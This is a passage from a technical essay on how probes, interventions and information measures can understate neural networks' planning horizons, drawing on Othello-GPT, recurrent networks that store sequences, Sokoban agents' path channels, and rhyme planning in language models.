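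Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network used this linear code. They added one of the probe's directions to the network's activations to make it treat a disc as the other colour, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear edit. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work found linear board codes even in single-layer transformers.

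Li and colleagues were right that the network tracked the board, but the code looked nonlinear because they had probed for it in the wrong terms. The robot's turn looks nonlinear for the same reason, and a linear probe for "is the exit to the west?" would succeed. A network could likewise plan a route as a list of compass directions. The turn at step 5 would then depend on the directions at steps 4 and 5 together, so a linear probe for left and right turns could miss a plan that a probe for compass directions would read perfectly.

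Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linearity makes sense only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and set of test data. Relabelling is easy to try before deciding that a plan is absent or nonlinear, but nobody can try every possible set of labels.

### Codes that resist a linear probe

Some codes are nonlinear for reasons unrelated to the labels. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports one in small recurrent networks called GRUs. A GRU reads one token at a time and carries everything it remembers in a single hidden state. Each network read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then had to repeat them in order. When it finished reading, its hidden state had to hold everything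 it was about to write, so the experimenters knew that the true represented horizon was as long as nine steps.

The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 activations, repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences perfectly. They stored each symbol as a pattern of activations and its place in the sequence as the size of that pattern. In a simplified version where each pattern is a tenth the size of the one before, the sequence F, C, K becomes

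h = e(F) + 0.1 e(C) + 0.01 e(K)

where e(F) is the pattern for F. The output layer detects the largest pattern, so the network writes F. It then receives F as its next input and removes that pattern from the hidden state, which leaves C as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

To test this account, the researchers changed one symbol in the stored sequence by subtracting its pattern and adding another symbol's pattern at the same size. In networks with 64 activations, this edit produced the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time. Edits that assumed a linear code for each symbol or pair of symbols worked at most 1 per cent of the time.

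Csordás and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear network to read the whole sequence at once, and both failed. Decoders succeeded when they read one symbol at a time, feeding each back in before reading the next. A researcher using an ordinary probe would probably have measured a horizon of one or two steps in a network that had stored nine.

It is unclear how common such codes are. Networks with 512 or more activations stored each position in its own linear part of the hidden state. Small networks also used linear codes when their outputs weren't fed back to them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that, in a later set of recurrent networks, linear probes read stored sequences almost perfectly in the simplest type but were less accurate at some positions in GRUs and the related LSTMs.

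Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they suggest that large language models could also develop such codes, because these models track an enormous number of features in relatively small hidden states. Limited space may not be a strong reason for them to do so, however. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold in linearly readable form may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, although nonlinear decoding allows more. A transformer can also attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens, so it has less need to fit a whole plan into one hidden state.

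Researchers have found other nonlinear shapes in large language models. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, and spirals for numbers in addition problems. These shapes don't necessarily prevent a linear probe from working. If seven days lie evenly around a circle, each is the furthest point in its own direction, so a weighted sum can pick it out.

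Sometimes a nonlinear probe finds little more than a linear one. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), information about contradictions seemed to disappear from a model's later layers. A linear probe there was wrong 86.1 per cent of the time, and a nonlinear probe with 128 hidden units was wrong 83.4 per cent. This is decent evidence against a simple nonlinear code, but both probes could have missed an onion code.

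### When the probe does the work

A more powerful probe might detect plans that a linear probe misses, but it might also compute the moves itself rather than find them in the activations. A chess position determines the best line of play, so a large enough probe with enough training could calculate the next ten moves from any activations that preserve the position, even if the network had considered only the first.

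Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check what a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

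| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the meaningless one. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely lowered its score on the real task and made it much more selective.

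Researchers have adapted control tasks to language models that reason in writing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying each state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A planning study could similarly shuffle the labels for the fifth upcoming move among games at the same stage.

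*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that random labels fixed for each word make an unnatural task, for which the best possible model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that measures how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the activations. This measure accounts for the probe's complexity and doesn't require the researcher to tune the probe's size.

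For plans, a bigger limitation is that control tasks test whether a probe can memorise, while the concern is that it can compute the plan itself. A nonlinear probe with a handful of hidden units can compute the XOR of two bits but can't memorise random labels for thousands of words. It would look highly selective even if the probe, rather than the network, were computing the robot's turn.

Running the probe on an untrained network is a useful second check. In the Othello experiments, the same nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 25 per cent on an untrained network, so a trace of the moves in the activations wasn't enough for it to work out the board. But a trained network may have computed all but the last step, like the first layer of Gray's transformer, and the probe could then compute that step itself.

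Linear probes can also mislead. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear probe recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 features. This is possible because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate nearly every smooth function of the input. To distinguish such a network from one trained to encode the quantities, Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the features from the quantities. This explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the features of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20 per cent in the untrained one.

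### Nonlinear probes chosen on principle

Researchers usually choose the size and shape of a nonlinear probe by habit or trial and error. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive the choice from two requirements.

The first is that the result shouldn't depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its information. Lee and Kondor prove that if two networks always give the same output scores, then under standard conditions their final hidden states differ only by an affine map, h′ = Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed shift. Any pattern that a family of probes can read in one network should then be readable in the other, so if the family contains the probe f(h), it must also contain f(Ah + b).

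The second requirement is simplicity, which Lee and Kondor define as having a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients that enter as a weighted sum. They prove that, apart from the trivial family containing only zero, the only families that meet both requirements are those consisting of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds the products of pairs of activations. The usual small neural network, whose hidden units have adjustable weights, doesn't qualify.

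Their tests confirm that a probe's degree matters. When they spread two bits at random over 64 activations and tested whether probes could tell if the bits were equal, a linear probe was right 50.1 per cent of the time and a degree-2 probe 100 per cent. On a parity task arranged around a circle, they varied the required degree N from 2 to 8. At every N, probes of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree N were right at least 98.5 per cent of the time.

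The number of coefficients grows quickly. For a hidden state of n numbers, a polynomial of degree 2 has (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 of them. With the 5,120 numbers in one of Qwen3-32B's hidden states, that is about 13 million for each possible answer. Lee and Kondor's remedy is a "low-rank" probe, which in its smallest version multiplies just two weighted sums and adds a linear part:

f(h) = α(v₁ · h + b₁)(v₂ · h + b₂) + w · h + c

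The bilinear probe that researchers used to find future moves in a chess network also multiplies pairs of activations.

Lee and Kondor tested whether their smallest probe could detect if a subject and verb agree in number, using three small language models from the Pythia family. The probe's inputs were the scores of simpler linear probes on the two words. It scored 0.90 to 0.96, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for a linear probe. The full degree-2 probe scored lower than the smallest one, at 0.82 to 0.87, probably because its many coefficients made it overfit.

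The same experiment shows that this method can't establish whether a model has itself compared two words. Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences so that the probe couldn't use clues about which sentence a word came from. The models had therefore never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed. The models supplied "singular" or "plural" for each word, and the probe did the comparison.

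Researchers also can't use the principle to choose the degree, and the proof about coordinates applies only to the final layer. A network may well store a plan for later steps in its middle layers, where Lee and Kondor expect the symmetry to be weaker or only approximate.

If a network encodes a future step as a simple combination of two features, a low-rank degree-2 probe can find it with a reasonable amount of data. Repeating the test with shuffled labels and with an untrained network can show whether memorisation explains the result. These tools help much less with an onion code, which Csordás and colleagues could read only by knowing or guessing that it had to be decoded in order. They also cannot show whether the network or the probe combined the two features, which requires an intervention on the activations, such as the edits that changed Othello-GPT's moves.

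## Plans spread over many positions and components

A probe can use only the activations it receives, so it can miss a plan even when its functional form matches how the network encodes that plan. If the network spreads the plan thinly over hundreds of activations, a probe on one of them finds almost nothing. The network may instead keep several complete copies of the plan, in which case a researcher can delete one without changing what the network does.

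### A hundred weak signals

Suppose a chess network attacks on the left in half of its games and on the right in the other half. A hundred of its activations are slightly higher, on average, before an attack on the left. Each activation also varies for other reasons, and this variation follows a bell curve and is independent across activations. For each activation, the gap between the two averages is 0.2 standard deviations of this other variation.

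The best rule for guessing from only one activation is to choose "left" whenever the activation is above the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is 0.1 standard deviations from each average, so the guess is right with probability Φ(0.1), or 54 per cent, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

If the researcher adds up n activations, the gap between the averages becomes n times as large. The random variation grows only by a factor of √n, because high and low values partly cancel. The gap is then 0.2√n standard deviations of the sum, and the accuracy is Φ(0.1√n):

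| Activations used | Gap in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 62% |
| 25 | 1 | 69% |
| 100 | 2 | 84% |
| 400 | 4 | 98% |

Testing the activations one at a time would probably miss the plan, since guessing scores 54 per cent or more in about one of every seven tests with 200 runs. A probe that receives all hundred can also fall short, because researchers often train probes with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A probe that kept only ten activations would be right 62 per cent of the time.

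Pooling activations helps less when they share random variation. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, using all hundred gives only 62 per cent accuracy, and adding more barely raises it.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that probing all of a trained network's layers together predicted its plan much better than probing any single layer. The network was a ResNet, which has no memory from one move to the next. They probed it for the direction in which a box would next leave each square, and scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of actual moves that the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 100. The best single layer scored 63.9 and all layers together scored 84.5, so a probe on one layer would have understated the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues think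 that different layers work out different parts of the plan, whereas in the chess example every activation carries the same information.

### Copies that cover for each other

Suppose a network stores its planned move in three places and plays whichever move is stored in at least two of them. A probe on any one of the three reads the plan perfectly. But if a researcher patches a different move into any one place, the other two still hold the original move, so the network plays as before. Testing each place separately therefore shows zero effect all three times, although patching the new move into any two places at once would change the network's move every time.

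Thinly spread plans cause a similar problem. If the chess network chooses its side from the sum of the hundred activations, patching one of them moves the sum, on average, by a hundredth of the difference between the two plans' sums, which will rarely change the choice.

Testing combinations of components can in principle reveal a plan spread across them, but there are too many combinations to test without guidance. A small Sokoban network with 96 components has 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples. Researchers need some idea of which components work together. Sometimes the group is small. In one language model, five attention heads (components that copy information between positions) carry a planned rhyme.

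The result of an intervention can also depend on the layer. In one set of levels that Bush and colleagues built for their Sokoban agent, pushing the nearest box straight onto a target blocks the only corridor to another box. The agent normally makes this mistake. To prevent it, they added a probe's vector for pushing the box out of the way. At the second of the agent's three layers, this worked no better than adding random vectors, even though their probes predicted future box moves best from that layer. Editing the agent's own planned path at the second layer was highly successful. At the third layer, editing the box plan worked much better than editing the path. Someone who edited only the box plan at the second layer might have concluded that the agent didn't use that plan.

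### A plan laid out on the board

The best-studied example of a plan spread over many parts of a network comes from agents that play Sokoban. The agents discussed here use DRC, a network design with a memory that carries over from move to move. Bush and colleagues' version plays on an 8 × 8 board and runs through its three layers three times before each move.

One set of probes predicted the direction in which a box would next leave each square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both had five possible answers, the four directions and "never", so a probe that read only the 32 activations at the square itself needed 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A larger probe that also read the eight neighbouring squares needed 1,440.

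The extra squares improved the scores only slightly. For box moves at the second layer, the small probe had an F1 of 91 to 93, depending on the direction, and the larger probe 93 to 94. For the agent's steps at the third layer, the small probe scored 80 to 84 and the larger probe about 87. Probes of the larger size that were given the raw board instead of the activations scored only 40 to 42 for boxes and 33 to 35 for the agent. Bush and colleagues also tried probes covering 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares and again gained little.

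The agent stores each planned move at the square where the move will happen. A probe on one square can easily read the move stored there, but it finds only that move. A researcher has to probe every square to see the whole route from a box to its target.

### Arrows without times

An arrow pointing left from a square means that the next box to leave that square will go left, whether that happens in three moves or forty. Most studies of planning horizons instead probe for what the network will do exactly k steps from now.

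Bush and colleagues tested that approach on the same agent. They trained linear probes to predict the agent's action at each move from one to ten ahead. Each probe received all 2,048 activations in a layer and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the small probe for a single square. These probes only slightly outperformed similar probes on the raw board, so Bush and colleagues rejected the idea that the agent plans a list of timed actions. The result rules out only a linear code for such a list, but the arrows explain the result well.

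Finding the agent's third move from the arrows means following the first arrow to a new square, following the arrow there to another square, and reading the arrow on that one. Which activations matter therefore depends on the earlier arrows. After four moves across open floor, the agent could be on any of up to 25 squares, and the arrow for its fifth move could be on any of them. A linear probe's weights for each square are fixed, so it can't use one arrow to locate the next.

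Some of the missing information may not be in the agent's activations. Bush and colleagues point out that the arrows usually show several routes without indicating which one the agent will take first. If the agent hasn't yet decided the order, even a perfect probe couldn't predict its tenth move, although the agent might already have planned a complete route for every box.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent for about two billion moves. For each box move the agent made, they checked how far in advance the probe had marked the right direction on that square. For at least 90 per cent of these moves, the probe had marked it 50 moves in advance. The median solution in the training levels is only 30 moves long, so the plan can cover an entire level. The probe's overall F1, which also counts predicted pushes that never happened, was 86.4.

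Researchers therefore measure a planning horizon of about fifty moves when they probe a DRC agent for what will happen at each square, but find little sign of a plan even within the first ten moves when they probe for what it will do at each step. The two teams trained separate agents and used different probes, but Bush and colleagues found the same contrast between squares and steps in a single agent.

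The plan also takes time to form, so a probe used only on the first move would find a shorter and less accurate plan than one used later. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five moves of each level when they trained their probes, because the plan was still incomplete. Its length and accuracy both increased over those moves. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level. On hard levels, the F1 of the decoded plan was 51 when the agent started a circle, compared with 68 at the same point in levels where it wasn't circling. The plan then grew by 2.03 squares per move during the circle, compared with 1.37 otherwise.

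### Changing one square at a time

Bush and colleagues steered their agent by editing many squares along a route and repeating the edit at every move. Taufeeque and colleagues later ran a stricter test on hard levels, in which they edited only the square where the box or agent stood and checked whether the box or agent moved in the new direction.

For boxes, the edit succeeded 49.3 per cent of the time. Many of the failures were in directions that would have jammed the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without jamming the box, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own path, the two rates were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent, even though the probe for that path had an F1 of 72.3.

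The 7.1 per cent may understate how much the agent uses its planned path. Taufeeque and colleagues think some of their failed edits may have left the network with contradictory information, because the other squares still held the old plan. When they stopped editing after forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues' edits to whole routes worked far more often, but they used simple levels made for the purpose, so the number of squares edited doesn't fully explain the difference.

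Once researchers in a later study of the same network knew which activations held the agent's path, they could change its move in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent using the probe. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because it includes moves when the agent was pushing a box, and the agent's path matters only when it isn't pushing one.

### Path channels

That study first appeared in 2025 as *Interpreting learned search*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, and then in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It explains how the network stores and draws the arrows.

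A channel is one of the 32 activations in a layer, taken across every square, so it forms a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand and identified 59 as *path channels*, which hold the plan. Twenty of these hold box moves in a single direction, ten hold the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. If a "box down" channel is highly active at a square, a box on that square will move down.

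The network has several channels for each direction, partly because a plan may use the same square twice. Suppose one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it going down. The network stores the first move in a short-term channel, which covers roughly the next ten moves, and the second in a long-term channel, which covers moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. After the first box has crossed, the network copies the second move into a short-term channel. The plan therefore distinguishes only roughly between sooner and later moves. A researcher who examined only the short-term channels would measure a horizon of about ten moves, although the network plans up to about fifty.

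The network computes its arrows with kernels, 3 × 3 grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours. It starts fragments of a route at the boxes and the targets. *Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen the fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn, so a route normally turns only when it can't go straight.

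The network writes negative values into the path channels at walls and other obstacles. The same kernels carry these values back along the route and erase its last few squares, so another route can replace it. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive in cases where part of a plan was about to fade. This preserved the plan 85.1 per cent of the time in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent of the time in short-term ones.

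When two routes leave the same square, their short-term channels suppress each other until only one stays active. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels aren't involved in this suppression, so the network can keep a later move without disturbing the next one.

On boards much larger than those used in training, the activations faded as the route grew, and in one large level the plan reached only 10 to 15 squares. The agent could solve a family of zig-zag levels only up to 15 × 15. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the agent solved them up to 25 × 25. The original limit therefore came from the strength of the signal, not the planning method.

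To see how much the network relied on the path channels, at a single step the researchers erased what those channels had stored from earlier moves, then let the network continue. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to a random 37 of them reduced the share by 41.3 per cent, while doing it to the 37 non-path channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent.

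These figures suggest that the plan is spread across the channels more than it is duplicated in them. If the path channels were interchangeable, the network should have coped well with losing 37 of the 59, but that loss caused 72 per cent of the full damage. Taufeeque and colleagues call the channels redundant, but they also describe uses for the extra ones. The extra channels separate near moves from distant ones. Having channels in different layers also lets the plan grow by several squares per move, because each layer can extend it by only one square at a time.

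The account is incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels and don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They also studied only one network playing one game. The network's design helped them a great deal because each layer is laid out like the board, so they knew roughly where to look for a move. A language model's hidden states are laid out by position in the text, which gives no such clue to where a plan for later text might be.

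### A whole prefix in one code

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues dealt with this by summarising all the places at once. They trained language models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small, OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model, and recorded the hidden states for every prompt token at every layer except the last. For a typical problem in one of their tasks, this came to 70 tokens × 11 layers × 768 activations, or 591,360 numbers.

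A second network compressed these numbers into one of 256 codes. It learned to choose codes from which a decoder could reconstruct as much of the original as possible. Another such network compressed the final hidden state before each output token, which determines the model's choice of that token, into one of 64 codes. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information:

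I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of runs with code a for the prompt and code b for the later state, p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each code separately, and the sum covers all pairs of codes. The result is zero if the prompt's code gives no information about the later state's code. Each value was divided by the largest in the same experiment.

In the first task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely determine which token can come next. The mutual information was highest for the first new token and fell to about a fifth of that by step 10. A larger model, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same rapid fall.

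The second task was to find a path through a network of numbered points. The prompt listed the links in random order, and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2 with two or four points in between. Here the mutual information stayed high for later points. On the short paths, the prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

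High mutual information doesn't prove that the model had already found the route. The list of links determines which routes are correct, so a good summary of the list alone would give some information about the later points. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy of the same length that began at the same point but ended somewhere else. On problems that the model solved, the researchers compared how much information the prompt's code gave about the decoy and about the correct path that the model didn't write. Both paths were in the list, so a plain copy of it should give equal information about each.

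| Training | Ratio, short paths | Problems solved | Ratio, long paths | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict the next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the hidden states held more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. This is good evidence that the model had processed the links in relation to the goal, but it may not have worked out the whole alternative path. The last intermediate point on each correct path is linked directly to the goal, point 2, so a model that had only identified the goal's neighbours would also hold more information about correct paths than about decoys.

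A probe for the model's next few tokens would miss these alternative paths because the model never writes them. If planning includes comparing options, a planning horizon measured only from the output leaves out part of the planning.

The ratios for long paths are much lower, but they aren't directly comparable with the other set. For long paths, the researchers kept only about a third of the layers and dropped the commas in the prompt to save computation. They also compared the prompt's code with the path's points one at a time instead of with a single code for the whole path. These changes could explain some of the fall from 7.60 to 1.45.

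Probes don't always need to read every position. In a separate experiment on ordinary web text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the most recent tokens and the last layers were the most informative about the next token. Once they knew the code for the final position, the 15 positions before it added relatively little information. This result supports the usual practice of probing the final position when the target is the next token, but they didn't report the same check for tokens further ahead.

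The method allows only relative comparisons. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that it also describes averages over many prompts, so it can't show what a model planned on a particular one. Their models are tiny by current standards.

The compression loses much of the information in the prompt's hidden states. On the short paths, the typical error in reconstructing them was 75 per cent of their overall size. A choice among 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits, but identifying one of the 650 possible pairs of intermediate points takes 9.3 bits, and one of the possible sets of four takes 18.5. When the researchers tested their method on artificial data with known mutual information, it ranked the cases correctly with every number of codes they tried, so the comparisons are probably sound. But a low value for a distant step could still mean that the network had planned the step and the code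 was too small to include it.

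## Plans held as goals and constraints instead of steps

Most probes for plans test for future steps, such as a move or a token, but a network may instead store a result it is working towards and leave the steps open. Such a probe can then miss the plan even if it has access to every activation and is flexible enough to read any encoding. In the same way, a driver may know she is going to Hamburg but not decide which way to turn at a junction until she reaches it, so nobody could detect that decision earlier.

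### Options and subgoals

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, usually describes behaviour one action at a time. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as a position in a building, and takes an action a. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended this description to courses of action that last many steps, called options.

An option has three parts. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent can begin the option. The policy π(s, a) gives the probability of taking action a in state s while the option is running. The termination condition β(s) gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s. For example, the agent can begin an option for opening a door wherever there is a door, the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open.

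None of these parts is a list of actions. The policy picks each action based on the agent's current state, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance whether a door is stiff or loose. A stiff door just takes more steps. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose among options, or plan sequences of them, as it would with single actions.

Sutton and colleagues define a subgoal by giving a value g(s) to each state in which an option may end. In a test environment made of rooms joined by hallways, the option for reaching a particular hallway had g = 1 at that hallway and g = 0 everywhere else outside the room. An option that ends after k steps is then worth, on average,

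E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k g(s_k)]

Here r₁ to r_k are the rewards the agent collects on the way, s_k is the state in which the option ends, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the hallway experiment every reward on the way was zero and γ was 0.9, so the agent could do better only by reaching the right hallway sooner. The agent learned a route to the end state that the subgoal specified.

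The researchers chose these subgoals. A neural network would have to develop its own, and its policies would be in its weights, which don't change from step to step. Its activations would need to hold only which option is running. The experiment had eight hallway options, so three bits would be enough.

### A 48-step plan behind a 12-step window

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a key, unlock a storeroom, pick up a box and take it to the loading bay. Each subgoal takes 12 moves. The robot's network stores all four subgoals in order, but works out individual moves only for the current one.

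At the start, the plan extends 48 moves ahead, but the activations contain only the first 12 moves. Even a perfect probe for individual moves can't decode the 13th, because the network hasn't computed it yet. After five moves, the probe can decode only the remaining seven, and just before the robot picks up the key, it can decode only one.

A researcher who averages over the whole task will measure an even shorter horizon. At a random moment, the move k steps ahead belongs to the current subgoal with probability (13 − k)/12, for k up to 12. If the probe is right about those moves and guesses among four directions for the rest, its accuracy is

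(13 − k)/12 + (k − 1)/48

A probe for individual moves, used on the network's activations at the start, is 100 per cent accurate for the next move, 50 per cent for the ninth and 31 per cent for the twelfth. From the thirteenth move on, its accuracy stays at 25 per cent, the rate for guessing. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the measured horizon is nine moves. A probe for subgoals, used on the same activations, would find the loading bay, which the robot reaches on move 48.

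Many networks wouldn't work out even 12 moves in advance, because a policy that picks each move from the robot's position and current subgoal needs only one at a time. A probe for moves would then show a horizon of one move.

The probe could do somewhat better than this if the subgoals made some of the later moves predictable. If the loading bay is always to the east, for example, a probe that can read the final subgoal will correctly predict that many of the last moves go east. Delays would make the probe do worse. If a blocked aisle adds three moves to the first subgoal, every later move happens three steps later than expected, so even a correct list of moves would score badly. The arrows in the Sokoban agent avoid this problem because they record where a box will go but not when.

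Interventions can miss a subgoal too. If a researcher replaces the third subgoal at the start, the robot's first 24 moves stay the same, so someone who watches only the first ten will see no effect.

### Why couplets make a good test

A rhyming couplet has the same structure as one of the robot's subgoals. The last word of the first line restricts how the second line can end, but leaves the words before that ending open. A researcher knows the goal and where the model has to meet it, and can change the goal by changing the last word of the first line.

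A model could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line, or it could settle on an ending earlier and lead up to it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides the second approach into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model forms a representation of the ending before reaching it. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to choose the words that come before the ending.

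Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if a model's representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and influences the words leading up to it. Their example of meeting only the first requirement is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation didn't influence that choice.

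In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the next word, so the model must already have some idea of the noun when it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen traced the internals of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. They found activations that represented "accountant" before the article, and setting these to zero made "an" less likely. Where models had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying these activations by five made "an" more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those models had part of the mechanism, though a test of their output alone would have suggested otherwise.

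In a task where the model has to choose "is" or "are" just before writing a number, smaller models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but it didn't influence their choice of verb one token earlier.

### Changing the rhyme in advance

Researchers at Anthropic first reported planning in couplets in 2025, in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their instrument was a transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses part of a model's computation as a very large number of *features*. It takes the activations h that enter one of the model's processing blocks and computes

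z = f(W h + b)

where W and b are learned weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. It then uses z to reconstruct what the block would have produced. Training keeps nearly all the numbers in z at zero for any given input, so that each one ideally responds to a single concept, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers can suppress or boost a feature and see how the output changes.

Maar and colleagues recount an experiment in which a model received a first line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", the model ended the line with that word.

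*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that these injections worked 70 per cent of the time across 25 poems, and only at the line break. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have had no plan, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. A missing feature would be another way for an instrument to understate planning.

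Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Anthropic's model, and transcoders are expensive to train. Maar and colleagues therefore used steering, which needs only a few dozen example lines. To change an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, they calculated

s = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ain" lines − average activations for "-ick" lines)

and added s to the activations at one token near the end of the first line. They did this for 20 pairs of rhymes in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair they used the layer and token where steering worked best. The second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended in the original one, except in a few models that were poor at rhyming anyway. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is present in models from one billion parameters upwards.

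The strength of the evidence for that conclusion depends on where the steering worked. In all the models, it worked at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. But the model has to rhyme with that word, so pushing the activations for "brick" towards those for "pain" may make it process the line as if it had ended in "pain". A model that did not start selecting a rhyme until the final word of the second line would then switch rhymes too.

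The line break is more informative because it has no sound. If information about the rhyme is present there, the model must have copied or computed it. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models.

Ma and Rui compared the same two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, linear probes predicted the rhyme word much better from the line break than from the token after it. In Gemma-3, this difference grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Without further tests, these results could have suggested that all large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

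They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, using five pairs of first lines such as one ending in "fright" and another in "fear". The figures below show how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
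| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

This is a strong null result for the line break, because the patch replaced all the activations at that position and so would have included even a nonlinear or thinly spread code. In the other models, the line break did contain rhyme information, but it had almost no effect on the rhyme. These models used the last word of the first line instead. A separate plan at the line break was therefore mostly unnecessary, because the text already contained the constraint.

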